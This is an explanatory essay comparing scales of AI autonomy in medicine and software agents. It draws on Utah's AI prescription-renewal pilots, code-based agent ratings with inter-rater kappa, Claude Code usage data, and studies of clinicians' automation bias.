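Doctronic's system first verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. It compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a prescription-data network, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and symptoms. If the answers are worrying or contradictory, it refers the case to a physician. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point.

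The approval step changes during the pilot, but the fallback stays the same. The last column of the table below shows the level of each phase under Bitterman's definitions. The agreement does not assign levels.

| Phase | Patients | When a physician reviews the AI's decisions | Bitterman level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | 2, assistive |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case | 3, autonomous with backup |
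| Three | All later patients | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month | 3, autonomous with backup |

The system moves from assistive to autonomous between the first and second phases, even if its software stays the same. Between the second and third phases, physicians stop reviewing at least nine renewals in ten, but its level doesn't change.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, written after the state released five months of results in May, also placed the pilot in its first phase. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told the publication that doctors were in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work". The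 state had announced the system as autonomous AI. Even if Pavelle is right, it was still assistive, at Level 2, because a renewal had no effect until a physician approved it.

A rating like this needs a date because human oversight can change as a pilot progresses. Utah's newer pilots have similar phases. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second refill service, August AI, whose prescribers will review refills in advance at first and only retrospectively later. HealthDay reports that August AI needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. In Nolla Health's acne pilot, the AI writes new prescriptions. A physician checks those for the first 100 patients before they are sent, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are sent, and then spot-checks at least 10% each month.

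The paperwork can also be misleading about who approves a prescription. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Doctronic's agreement protects providers from certain enforcement action if they are only the "named prescriber" and have no direct contact with the patient. Treating the name on the label as proof of a physician's approval would therefore assign the later phases of these pilots too low a level of autonomy.

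The screener is clearly on the autonomous side of Bitterman's scale, but whether it is at Level 3 or Level 4 depends on what counts as backup. A specialist who examines a patient after a positive result can discover a false alarm, but a patient with a false negative is not referred to one. The more dangerous error therefore has no backup, which is a reason to choose Level 4.

### Assistive on paper

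A clinician may also approve an AI's output without really checking it. If a radiologist signs off every mark an assistive program makes, the program is in effect making the decisions. Its level would stay the same, as with SAE's inattentive drivers, but a hospital that relied on the radiologist to catch errors would have less protection than the level implied.

This could easily happen with prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes in its memorandum that covering clinicians in ordinary primary care often work through queues of refill requests with limited review of each patient's recent tests, although national data on this are sparse. If physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations as lightly, the pilot's first phase would be Level 2 on paper but close to Level 3 in practice.

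The early results suggest that they did not. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

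These figures also give an idea of what the next level would involve. The physicians wanted more information on about 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%). At the same rate in the second phase, roughly one request in 15 would reach the pharmacy before a physician could ask for more information. But the sample was small, and according to the state's early update, Doctronic classed the disagreements reported by then as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst.

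### Reading the code

Cihon and colleagues read systems' source code, without running it, to find out more directly what the developers had allowed each system to do. This is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk of an agent doing damage while it runs. They chose ten applications built with AutoGen, five of them popular and five that they considered significant for other reasons. Three researchers scored each application on five attributes, with three levels for each, and then agreed on a final score.

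The table shows the number of applications at each level in brackets. The last column shows how well the three raters agreed before they settled on a score, measured by Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order (2) | Order is flexible, but interactions are limited (5) | No limit on interactions (3) | 0.67 |
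| Human in the loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user on when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power (1) | Container that protects the host machine (2) | Internet and host machine (7) | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) | 0.47 |
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Ready-made tools (2) | Can run any code (8) | 0.30 |

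The raters looked for particular settings, or "flags". For orchestration, they checked the maximum number of rounds or automatic replies. A limit of one or less meant lower autonomy, a limit above one meant middle, and no limit meant higher. They found actions harder to score because developers could add their own tools or use a second framework, so the relevant code might not be where the raters expected it. For observability, they had trouble distinguishing logs that help a developer fix bugs from information that helps a user supervise the agent.

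Two of the applications show how the choice of unit can affect the score. GraphRAG_Ollama answers questions from data, and Dream Team develops software. Cihon and colleagues write that both have one sub-agent that involves a human and others that run without one. Under their list of flags, this mixture should give a middle score for human involvement. Yet GraphRAG_Ollama scored "lower" and Dream Team "higher", which suggests the raters gave more weight to the supervised agent in one case and to the unsupervised agents in the other.

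Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, but Composio consistently overrode the default that runs an agent's code inside a protected container. A rater who had read only AutoGen's documentation would have missed this. But a rater cannot tell from code how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation or whether its user will pay attention.

### Measuring agreement

Across all five attributes, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. By that standard, only orchestration and human involvement passed when taken separately. The formula is:

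κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the raw agreement, the share of pairs of raters who chose the same level for the same system. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if raters picked levels at random but used each one as often as they really did. It equals the sum of the squares of each level's share of all ratings.

Suppose three raters place four systems on a scale with three levels:

| System | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Pairs that agree |
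|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low | Low | 3 of 3 |
| B | Low | Middle | Middle | 1 of 3 |
| C | Middle | Middle | High | 1 of 3 |
| D | High | High | High | 3 of 3 |

Eight of the 12 pairs agree, so P is 0.67. Each level received a third of the ratings, so Pₑ is three times one-ninth, or 0.33. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.50. The raters achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

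Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can be low when most systems belong at one level. This may explain part of the poor result for actions, where eight of the ten applications ended up at the same level. If the raters used the levels in the same proportions as the final scores, chance agreement would be 68% for actions and 38% for orchestration. The published kappas would then correspond to raw agreement of about 78% for actions and 80% for orchestration. The raters may therefore have agreed almost equally often on both attributes, even though the kappa for actions is less than half the kappa for orchestration.

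Agreement also depends on the number of levels. If the example's scale had only two levels, with Low and Middle merged, the raters would no longer disagree about system B. Raw agreement would rise to 0.83 and kappa to 0.63. Splitting a level can never raise raw agreement, because raters who disagreed before still disagree, and some who agreed may now choose different halves.

Splitting a level can raise or lower kappa, because it also reduces the agreement expected by chance. Suppose Rater 1 had put system B at Middle like the others. With two levels, raw agreement would stay at 0.83 and kappa at 0.63. With three levels, raw agreement would also be 0.83, but kappa would be 0.74. An extra level therefore raises kappa if raters can recognise it reliably and lowers it otherwise.

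Cihon and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could have more levels, which would need a new test of agreement. Fleiss's kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious, so on a ten-level scale a disagreement between levels 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 10. Weighted versions of kappa count smaller disagreements as less serious, but someone has to decide how far apart the levels are.

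### Observing the system in use

Documents and code describe how a developer has set up a system, but users can change many parts of that setup. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, examined how people used the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the data came from Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks the user to approve each action, though users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%.

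Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A user who switched from the first approach to the second would have moved the agent from low-action to medium-action autonomy on the OECD's scale. A rating based on the default settings would be wrong for a large share of the sessions.

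The length of a turn can be used to measure autonomy without human judgement. Anthropic calls the measure imperfect, and a faster model can finish the same work in a shorter turn without being any less autonomous. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. It did not jump when new models came out, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks.

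For agents its customers had built, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls, such as a request to run code or send a message. It had Claude score 998,481 of these calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. The scores are ordinal, so their averages are only a rough guide.

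About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. The figure could be higher, because a customer's staff might review an agent's work somewhere Anthropic cannot see. Some of the riskiest actions may have been tests. Anthropic checked Claude's scores against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the customers' data. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research work Claude "leads". That index has a similar weakness, because the company's own models made the ratings.

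Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations, so its results also come from an interested party. According to Fierce Healthcare, Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

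## How the levels of one scale map onto another

A hospital may know a product's AMA category from its billing code but need its Bitterman level to decide how much backup to provide. It then needs a mapping, which is a rule for finding the level or levels of one scale that correspond to a given level of another. Matching the numbers is the simplest rule but usually wrong, because the scales measure different things.

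### Matching duties instead of numbers

A more reliable method is to list the jobs that each level on both scales leaves to people, from setting the goal to serving as fallback, and then pair the levels that leave the same jobs, whatever their numbers or names. The last step is to compare the operating domains, because two levels can leave people the same jobs but cover very different patients or places.

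*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses similar reasoning to adapt the SAE levels to an organisation's information systems. It calls the adaptation "not mechanical" and matches features that serve the same purpose in each setting. The conditions in which a policy is valid replace the car's operating domain, and returning the system to a stable state replaces bringing the car to a safe stop. This approach would leave gaps in medicine, because nobody can return a patient to their state before an incision.

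The table below applies the method to eight scales. Each column shows a job that people still do. A match is exact if the level always leaves people that job, and partial if it does so only for some systems or with an extra condition. "Missing" means no level on the scale describes that arrangement. The matches are judgements based on the published definitions.

| Scale | Everything | The work, with help | Approve each decision | Watch throughout | Take over if needed | No duties |
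|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0 (exact) | 1 (exact) | Missing | 2 (exact) | 3 (exact) | 4, 5 (exact) |
| Yang | 0 (exact) | 1 (exact) | 3 (partial) | 2, 4 (partial) | Missing | 5 (exact) |
| Bitterman | Missing | 1 (exact), 2 (partial) | 2 (partial) | Missing | 3 (exact) | 4, 5 (exact) |
| Lyell | Missing | Assistive, autonomous information (exact) | Autonomous decision (partial) | Autonomous decision (partial) | Autonomous decision (partial) | Autonomous decision (partial) |
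| AMA | Missing | Assistive, augmentative (exact) | Autonomous I (partial) | Autonomous II, III (partial) | Missing | Missing |
| Feng | Missing | L1 (exact), L2 (partial) | L1, L4 (partial) | L2, L3 (partial) | L4 (partial) | L5 (partial) |
| Morris | 0 (exact) | 1 (exact), 2, 3 (partial) | Missing | 4 (partial) | 5 (partial) | 5 (partial) |
| Mitchell | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

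The SAE and Bitterman scales match from Level 3 upward. They differ below that because SAE has no level for a car that proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the driver's consent, and the Bitterman scale doesn't cover software that acts while a clinician watches continuously.

Yang's numbers appear out of order because the scale grades who plans the work, while the columns are arranged by stage of the work, from start to finish. A surgeon approves the robot's plan at Level 3, but watches the robot at Levels 2 and 4.

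Feng's L5 only partly matches "no duties" because Feng's scale also grades what people are able to do. A passenger in an SAE Level 4 car does not need to drive but may be able to. Even at Lee and colleagues' highest level for surgical robots, the surgeon can intervene safely, whereas the user of a Feng L5 agent can only switch it off.

Approval also appears at two levels of Feng's scale. An L1 agent must wait until the user calls on it or approves its action, while an L4 agent needs approval only for consequential actions. A purchaser who knows only that an agent has an approval button can't tell whether the agent is near the bottom or the top of the scale.

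Mitchell's levels match none of the table's columns, even though Mitchell and colleagues list who is in control at each level. The decisions they assign to the human are the developer's, and the developer may have made them months before anyone used the program. The user could therefore have any of the jobs in the table at any Mitchell level.

### A test for a clean mapping

A mapping from scale A to scale B is clean if it meets two conditions for every pair of systems, x and y:

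- If A(x) = A(y), then B(x) = B(y). Systems that share a level on A also share one on B.
- If A(x) > A(y), then B(x) ≥ B(y). A higher level on A never leads to a lower one on B.

The second condition allows a mapping to merge two levels on A into one level on B, but no mapping can split a level. If products occupy all five Bitterman levels, nobody can recover those levels from Lyell's three.

Four systems are enough to try the test: a program that flags suspicious areas on a mammogram, the retinopathy screener, a robot that sutures along a line the surgeon indicates, and Doctronic's prescription agent. The agent has two rows because its oversight changes during the pilot.

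| System | What people still do | Bitterman | Lyell | AMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-flagging aid | Read the image and decide | 1 | Assistive | Assistive |
| Retinopathy screener | Act on the diagnosis without checking it | 4 (arguably 3) | Autonomous decision | Autonomous I |
| Suturing robot | Plan, start and watch the stitching | No match | No match | No match |
| Prescription agent, first phase | Approve each renewal | 2 | Autonomous decision | Autonomous I |
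| Prescription agent, later phases | Review renewals afterwards | 3 | Autonomous decision | Autonomous III |

The image-flagging aid is the easiest to place. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains that assistive software does not reduce the physician's work, and a radiologist who uses the aid still has to read the whole image. The suturing robot is at Yang Level 2 but has no counterpart on the other three scales, so it can't be used to test mappings between them.

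The mapping from AMA to Bitterman fails both conditions. The screener and the first-phase prescription agent are both at AMA Autonomous I, but the screener is at Bitterman Level 4 and the agent is at Level 2. The later-phase agent is higher than the screener on the AMA scale (III against I) but lower on Bitterman's (3 against 4). Placing the screener at Bitterman Level 3 would remove this reversal, but the first condition would still fail because the first-phase agent would remain at Level 2.

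The levels of the two scales don't match because the scales classify software by different points between its output and its effect on the patient. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* describes the screener, now sold as LumineticsCore, as making the diagnosis without human oversight. That puts it high on Bitterman's scale, but a positive result leads to treatment only if a doctor refers the patient, which keeps the screener at the AMA's lowest autonomous level. A doctor must also act with the first-phase prescription agent, but that doctor reviews the agent's decision.

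A patient with a negative result, meaning little or no retinopathy and no macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), should be tested again in 12 months. The patient may go that year without a doctor looking at the images. A hospital could not tell this from the AMA level alone, because the same level covers software whose every recommendation a physician checks.

A hospital can still use the mapping if it accepts a range of levels. In these examples, AMA Autonomous I corresponds to Bitterman Levels 2 through 4. To narrow the range, the hospital has to find out whether a clinician reviews the software's conclusion or only acts on it.

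The systems in the table pass the test when the mapping runs from AMA to Lyell, but fail in the other direction because Lyell's "autonomous decision" maps to both Autonomous I and Autonomous III.

The mapping from AMA categories to Lyell's levels, which worked for the earlier systems, fails for a program that measures heart rhythm from an ECG. The program is at the middle level of Lyell's scale, "autonomous information". Under the AMA's 2026 wording, measurement alone is not enough for the augmentative category, so the program is assistive. The image-flagging aid is also assistive but has a different Lyell level. A mapping that works for a few systems may therefore fail on the next one, and a single failure is enough to show that it isn't clean.

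### Which human?

The method also requires both scales to refer to the same person. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* describes the SAE levels in terms of three participants: the human driver, the automation system and the other parts of the vehicle. Only one of these is human, so it is clear whose duties count. A prescription involves a patient, a physician and a pharmacist, so the mapping has to specify which of them it refers to.

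Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever first requests the agent's services. For the prescription agent, that is the patient. The patient answers questions about symptoms and side effects but does not plan the work, which probably makes the agent an L4. When the pilot moves from its first phase to its second, the Feng level stays the same because the patient's role does not change, but the Bitterman level rises from 2 to 3 because the physician no longer approves renewals beforehand.

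A mapping from Feng to Bitterman therefore fails on this one product. Treating the physician as the user might make the numbers match more often, but the scale would no longer be Feng's. The problem would not arise in a hospital where the same doctor makes the request and reviews the result.

### Misleading numbers and names

A level number such as 3 means little without its scale. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) draws on scales for driving, surgical robots and AI agents to define three levels for medical agents: assisted, cooperative and fully autonomous. Level 3 is the top of this scale, but it is in the middle of most of the others.

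| Scale | What changes between Level 2 and Level 3 |
|---|---|
| SAE | The driver no longer has to watch the road |
| Yang | The robot draws up the plan, and a person selects or approves it |
| Bitterman | A clinician no longer decides beforehand |
| Feng | The user can no longer take over the agent's work |
| Morris | The AI becomes an equal partner instead of waiting for a request |
| Zhu | The agent runs a whole clinical workflow and calls a person for exceptions |

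Zhu's Level 3 agent is called "fully autonomous" but still has human fallback, so its duties resemble SAE Level 3 more than SAE Level 5. Zhu and colleagues write that no current system fully achieves Zhu's Level 3. This is compatible with the retinopathy screener's high Bitterman level, because the screener does only one part of the workflow that level covers, which runs from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up. Zhu's first two levels both require a clinician to review the output before acting. They differ in how much initiative the agent takes. At Level 1 it responds to requests, and at Level 2 it breaks the task down and chooses tools.

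The threshold between Levels 3 and 4 also varies. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, a Level 3 system performs actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, and a Level 4 system also performs highly critical ones. The equivalent SAE threshold concerns fallback, not how dangerous the roads are.

Some scales start at 0 and others at 1, but renumbering them does not make their levels equivalent. At Level 0 of the SAE, Yang and Morris scales, a person does everything. The Bitterman and Feng scales start at Level 1, where the software already gives some help. Subtracting 1 from every Feng level would pair SAE Level 0 with Feng L1, where the agent can already suggest searches and write code. Keeping the original numbers gives a better match at the bottom, but it pairs SAE Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed, with Feng L2,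 where the user and agent divide up the planning.

Names cause similar errors. Matching the word "consultant" would pair Morris Level 2 with Feng L3, although the consultant is the AI in the first and the user in the second. "Operator" is the user's role at Feng L1, but it was also the name of an OpenAI product that Feng and colleagues place at L2, and they warn readers in a footnote not to confuse the two. Lassiter and Bent also warn about the name of Morris Level 5, "Agent", because most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

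Most clinical scales have no levels for goal-setting, because clinical software usually works toward an aim set by a clinician, a guideline or the developer, such as detecting one disease or keeping blood sugar in a range. These scales therefore have no equivalent of Zeigler's third level, at which a system develops its own objectives, or of the top of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity. A system at Bitterman Level 5 could treat any patient in any hospital without setting the criteria for successful treatment. A mapping should mark those general-purpose levels as unmatched, not pair them with the highest clinical level just because both are at the top.

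### Published comparisons

Cihon and colleagues include a table in their appendix that sets five scales side by side. Besides SAE's and Yang's, it has a scale of human oversight by Simmler and Frischknecht, one from the software company LangChain for how much a language model controls a program, and one from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, for the length of the tasks an AI can complete. In condensed form it reads:

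| Row | SAE | Yang | Simmler and Frischknecht | LangChain | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | No autonomy | No autonomy | Ordinary code | None |
| 1 | Support with steering | Assistance | Human decides with AI support | One call to a language model | A few minutes |
| 2 | Support with steering and acceleration | Human keeps discrete control | Human approves each action | Model produces outputs at several steps that a human has specified | Several minutes |
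| 3 | System drives, human is fallback | Human selects the plan and oversees its execution | AI acts if the human does not veto | Model chooses steps and a single action from a human's list | Under an hour to a few hours |
| 4 | System is its own fallback | System decides under human oversight | AI acts, then informs the human | Model chooses steps and actions from a human's list | A day |
| 5 | Unlimited environment | Full automation | AI acts independently | Model's actions have no fixed limits | A week or a month |

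The table works well as a catalogue, and Cihon and colleagues call it a comparative overview, not a conversion chart. But its shared row numbers make it easy to mistake for a conversion chart. In row 2, the SAE driver watches a car that is already steering itself, while a system on Simmler and Frischknecht's scale does nothing until a human approves. A distracted human would therefore be a danger in the SAE case but would only cause a delay on the other scale.

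The levels in row 3 match less well. The SAE driver can attend to something else, but Yang's surgeon oversees the robot as it carries out the plan, and a human with a veto has to pay enough attention to use it in time. In row 4, an SAE car needs no human to take over within its operating domain, whereas a doctor supervises Yang's robot. The suturing robot belongs in row 2 of Yang's column, because the surgeon indicates where to stitch, but it is closest to row 3 of Simmler and Frischknecht's, because it stitches unless the surgeon steps in.

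METR's column measures capability, so an agent that can finish a day's work belongs in row 4 even if it asks permission before every step, which would put it in row 2 of the oversight column. LangChain's column has the same weakness as Mitchell's scale, because it describes the program but not the user's duties. The two also number similar things differently, with a "router" fourth of LangChain's six levels and second of Mitchell's five.

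Festor and colleagues avoid some of these problems by defining one scale and illustrating each of its five levels with an example from driving and one from drug dosing. The two examples at each level match because they illustrate the same definition. At Level 2, for instance, a car follows the motorway lane while the driver keeps both hands on the wheel, and an AI changes a patient's dose while doctors continually check it.

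Even this scale does not match SAE's level for level. Festor's driving example for Level 1 is satellite navigation, which does none of the driving and so leaves the car at SAE Level 0, the same level as a car with no assistance. A car with no driving controls is at Festor Level 4 whether it works only in one city (SAE Level 4) or everywhere (SAE Level 5). A car's level on either scale therefore does not always determine its level on the other.

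Festor and colleagues also point out that a self-driving car must control the intervention directly, but a clinical system may not need to. A mapping from cars to medicine that matched only physical actions would leave out an AI that sets doses for a nurse to give.

A single application can span several levels. Mirsky's review discusses research on robots that guide people with impaired vision, in which the robot and the person share control and also interact socially. This blurs the boundary between L1 on Mirsky's scale, where the system supports a person's actions, and L2 and L3, where it does part of the work itself. The review also lists a ten-level scale for robots that runs from manual control to full automation. The ninth level is "supervisory control", a term Sheridan and Verplank used for a whole way of working.

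### One number for several variables

These failures occur because a machine can take over one job without taking over another, while an ordered scale allows only one sequence. For example, the IEC lists four functions for medical equipment: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. If either a person or a machine performs each function, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. A sequence in which the machine gains at least one function at each step and loses none can include at most five of them.

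One of the arrangements that Lee's scale excludes is quite ordinary. Software might plan an operation and do nothing else, leaving a surgeon to approve the plan, carry it out by hand and watch for problems. The scale has no level for this because a robot that generates the plan also executes it at every level where it does so.

Cihon and colleagues' method, with three levels on each of five attributes, allows 3⁵ = 243 profiles. A sequence in which autonomy never falls on any attribute can include at most 11 of them. Composio and h2oGPT, two of the applications they rated, have the same scores for actions, environment and observability. Composio's agents interact in a fixed order but never consult the user, while h2oGPT's interact more flexibly but consult the user on when to stop. Each application is more autonomous than the other on one attribute, so ranking them requires deciding whether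 flexible interaction matters more than operating without consulting the user.

In 2012, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop arguing over definitions of autonomy levels. The board thought levels drew too much attention to the computer and too little to how people and computers work together. A military system can also be at several levels at once, because people may control some of its functions while the computer controls others. The board wanted designers to consider how the division of work between people and computers varies with a person's position and over the course of a mission, and what trade-offs it involves.

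In 2018, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether levels had helped anyone design automation for complex workplaces, such as the control room of a nuclear power plant, and considered abandoning levels. Some current research makes mapping between scales more difficult. Mirsky describes a model in which a robot chooses its own level of autonomy based on how expert the user seems, so the same robot could have a different level with each user.

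In the same 2018 debate, Mica Endsley replied to the critics, arguing that levels give designers a useful way to describe and compare their options. Christopher Wickens also defended combining levels with stages of information processing, as Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed in 2000. Experiments had linked more automation to better routine performance and to worse human performance when the automation failed. A scale that predicts this trade-off is useful even if it leaves things out, though Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the pattern held in realistic workplaces.

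The objection that one system can have several levels is easier to answer, because each function can be rated separately. SAE rates the feature in use instead of the whole car, and Shujaat rates individual dental tasks. This works when a system's functions are at different levels, but not when a single function, such as operation planning, doesn't fit the sequence of levels.

Levels are also a convenient way to limit an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer would submit the agent with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. Other developers could then predict how it would work with their own agents. For example, a group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of L5 agents might hardly communicate.

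The certificate would apply only to one set of tools and one environment, and changing either could invalidate it. Even this use of a single level therefore depends on information about the tools and environment.

### Profiles

The alternative is a profile with a separate entry for each dimension. *OS-MAP* (2025), a test for agents that operate computers, has two dimensions: the level of automation, from L1 to L5, and how widely the agent's abilities transfer to different kinds of task. Changing a computer's wallpaper can appear at all five automation levels, depending on how the person and the agent divide the work. Because the dimensions are separate, an agent can rank high on automation for a few tasks without seeming to be good at everything.

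*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight dimensions for clinical AI. Five describe the clinical work: the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the provider's role and the task. The other three describe how the AI engages with human reasoning. One of these is the authority people assign to the AI, so autonomy is only a small part of the profile.

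A model may perform worse outside the hospital that developed it even though its autonomy level stays the same, which is a good reason to record more than the level. Safavi-Naini and colleagues cite analyses in which fewer than 6% of externally validated radiology models maintained their original performance.

Eight dimensions produce billions of combinations, and Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that success in one combination gives minimal evidence about another. If that is literally true, almost any product would be impossible to validate, since no hospital could test more than a few combinations. Profiles that long are also hard to compare, because two products will nearly always differ somewhere and the profile doesn't show which differences matter. Cihon and colleagues chose a profile for their own method but suggest that later versions could reflect the more holistic levels used in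 other fields. They left goal-setting, interaction between agents and fallback out of the scoring because code inspection alone might not reveal them.

For the four example systems, a short profile of duties is enough to show where the mappings went wrong:

| System | Chooses | Approves beforehand | Acts | Monitors | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-flagging aid | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
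| Retinopathy screener | Software | Nobody | Doctor | Specialist, after a positive result | Specialist, after a positive result |
| Suturing robot | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Prescription agent, first phase | Software | Physician | Software | Physician | Physician |
| Prescription agent, later phases | Software | Nobody | Software | Physician, afterwards | Physician |

The later-phase agent has taken over at least as much as the first-phase agent in every column, so any sensible scale should rank it at least as high. The screener and the suturing robot can't be ranked this way, because the screener makes a choice and leaves the action to a doctor, while the robot carries out a surgeon's choice. The screener will therefore rank above the robot on a scale that grades decisions and below it on one that grades physical work.

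## How oversight and responsibility change as autonomy rises

The duties in these profiles protect patients only if people can carry them out. A physician may approve a wrong prescription without noticing the error, and a surgeon may be slow to see that a robot needs help. The typical failure changes as the person does less:

| Arrangement | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reads the AI's advice | A program that flags suspicious areas on a mammogram | The clinician follows bad advice, or misses what the program missed |
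| A clinician approves each action | Doctronic's prescription agent in its first phase | The clinician approves without really checking |
| A clinician monitors and takes over | Software that adjusts an anaesthetic | The clinician notices a failure too late, or is out of practice |
| No clinician is involved at the time | A negative result from the retinopathy screener | Nobody catches the error |

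### Reading advice

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong output or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is evidence of this bias in AI-assisted diagnosis, but its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are.

Experiments usually measure the first kind of error by showing clinicians some wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, offered ChatGPT-4o's advice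 to physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, on questions about skin disease. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI.

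| Study | Participants and task | Effect of wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, 50 mammograms | Correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians, six written cases | Scores for diagnostic reasoning were 14 points lower across all six cases |
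| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians, 736 decisions | Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had one and the AI did not |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts, 20 images | 7% of AI-aided estimates went from right to wrong |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists, 5,264 AI-assisted readings | 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong |

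These results look inconsistent partly because they are percentages of different totals. In the lung study, the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them, but in 81 of those they had also been wrong without the AI. The remaining 12 are 10% of the wrong predictions and about 0.2% of all readings. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, the researchers first built the radiologists' trust and then made 30% of the suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against generalising its figures directly to practice.

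Only half the cases in the Pakistani trial contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than 14 points. If the other cases made no difference, it was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it could not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced their accuracy below their unaided level.

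Advice can also pull a judgement part of the way. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's figure, which gives the AI a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea and found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. A high weight does not prove bias, because relying on the AI may be sensible if it is accurate. The AI's influence grew when the experts had to hurry. They did not change right estimates to wrong ones more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

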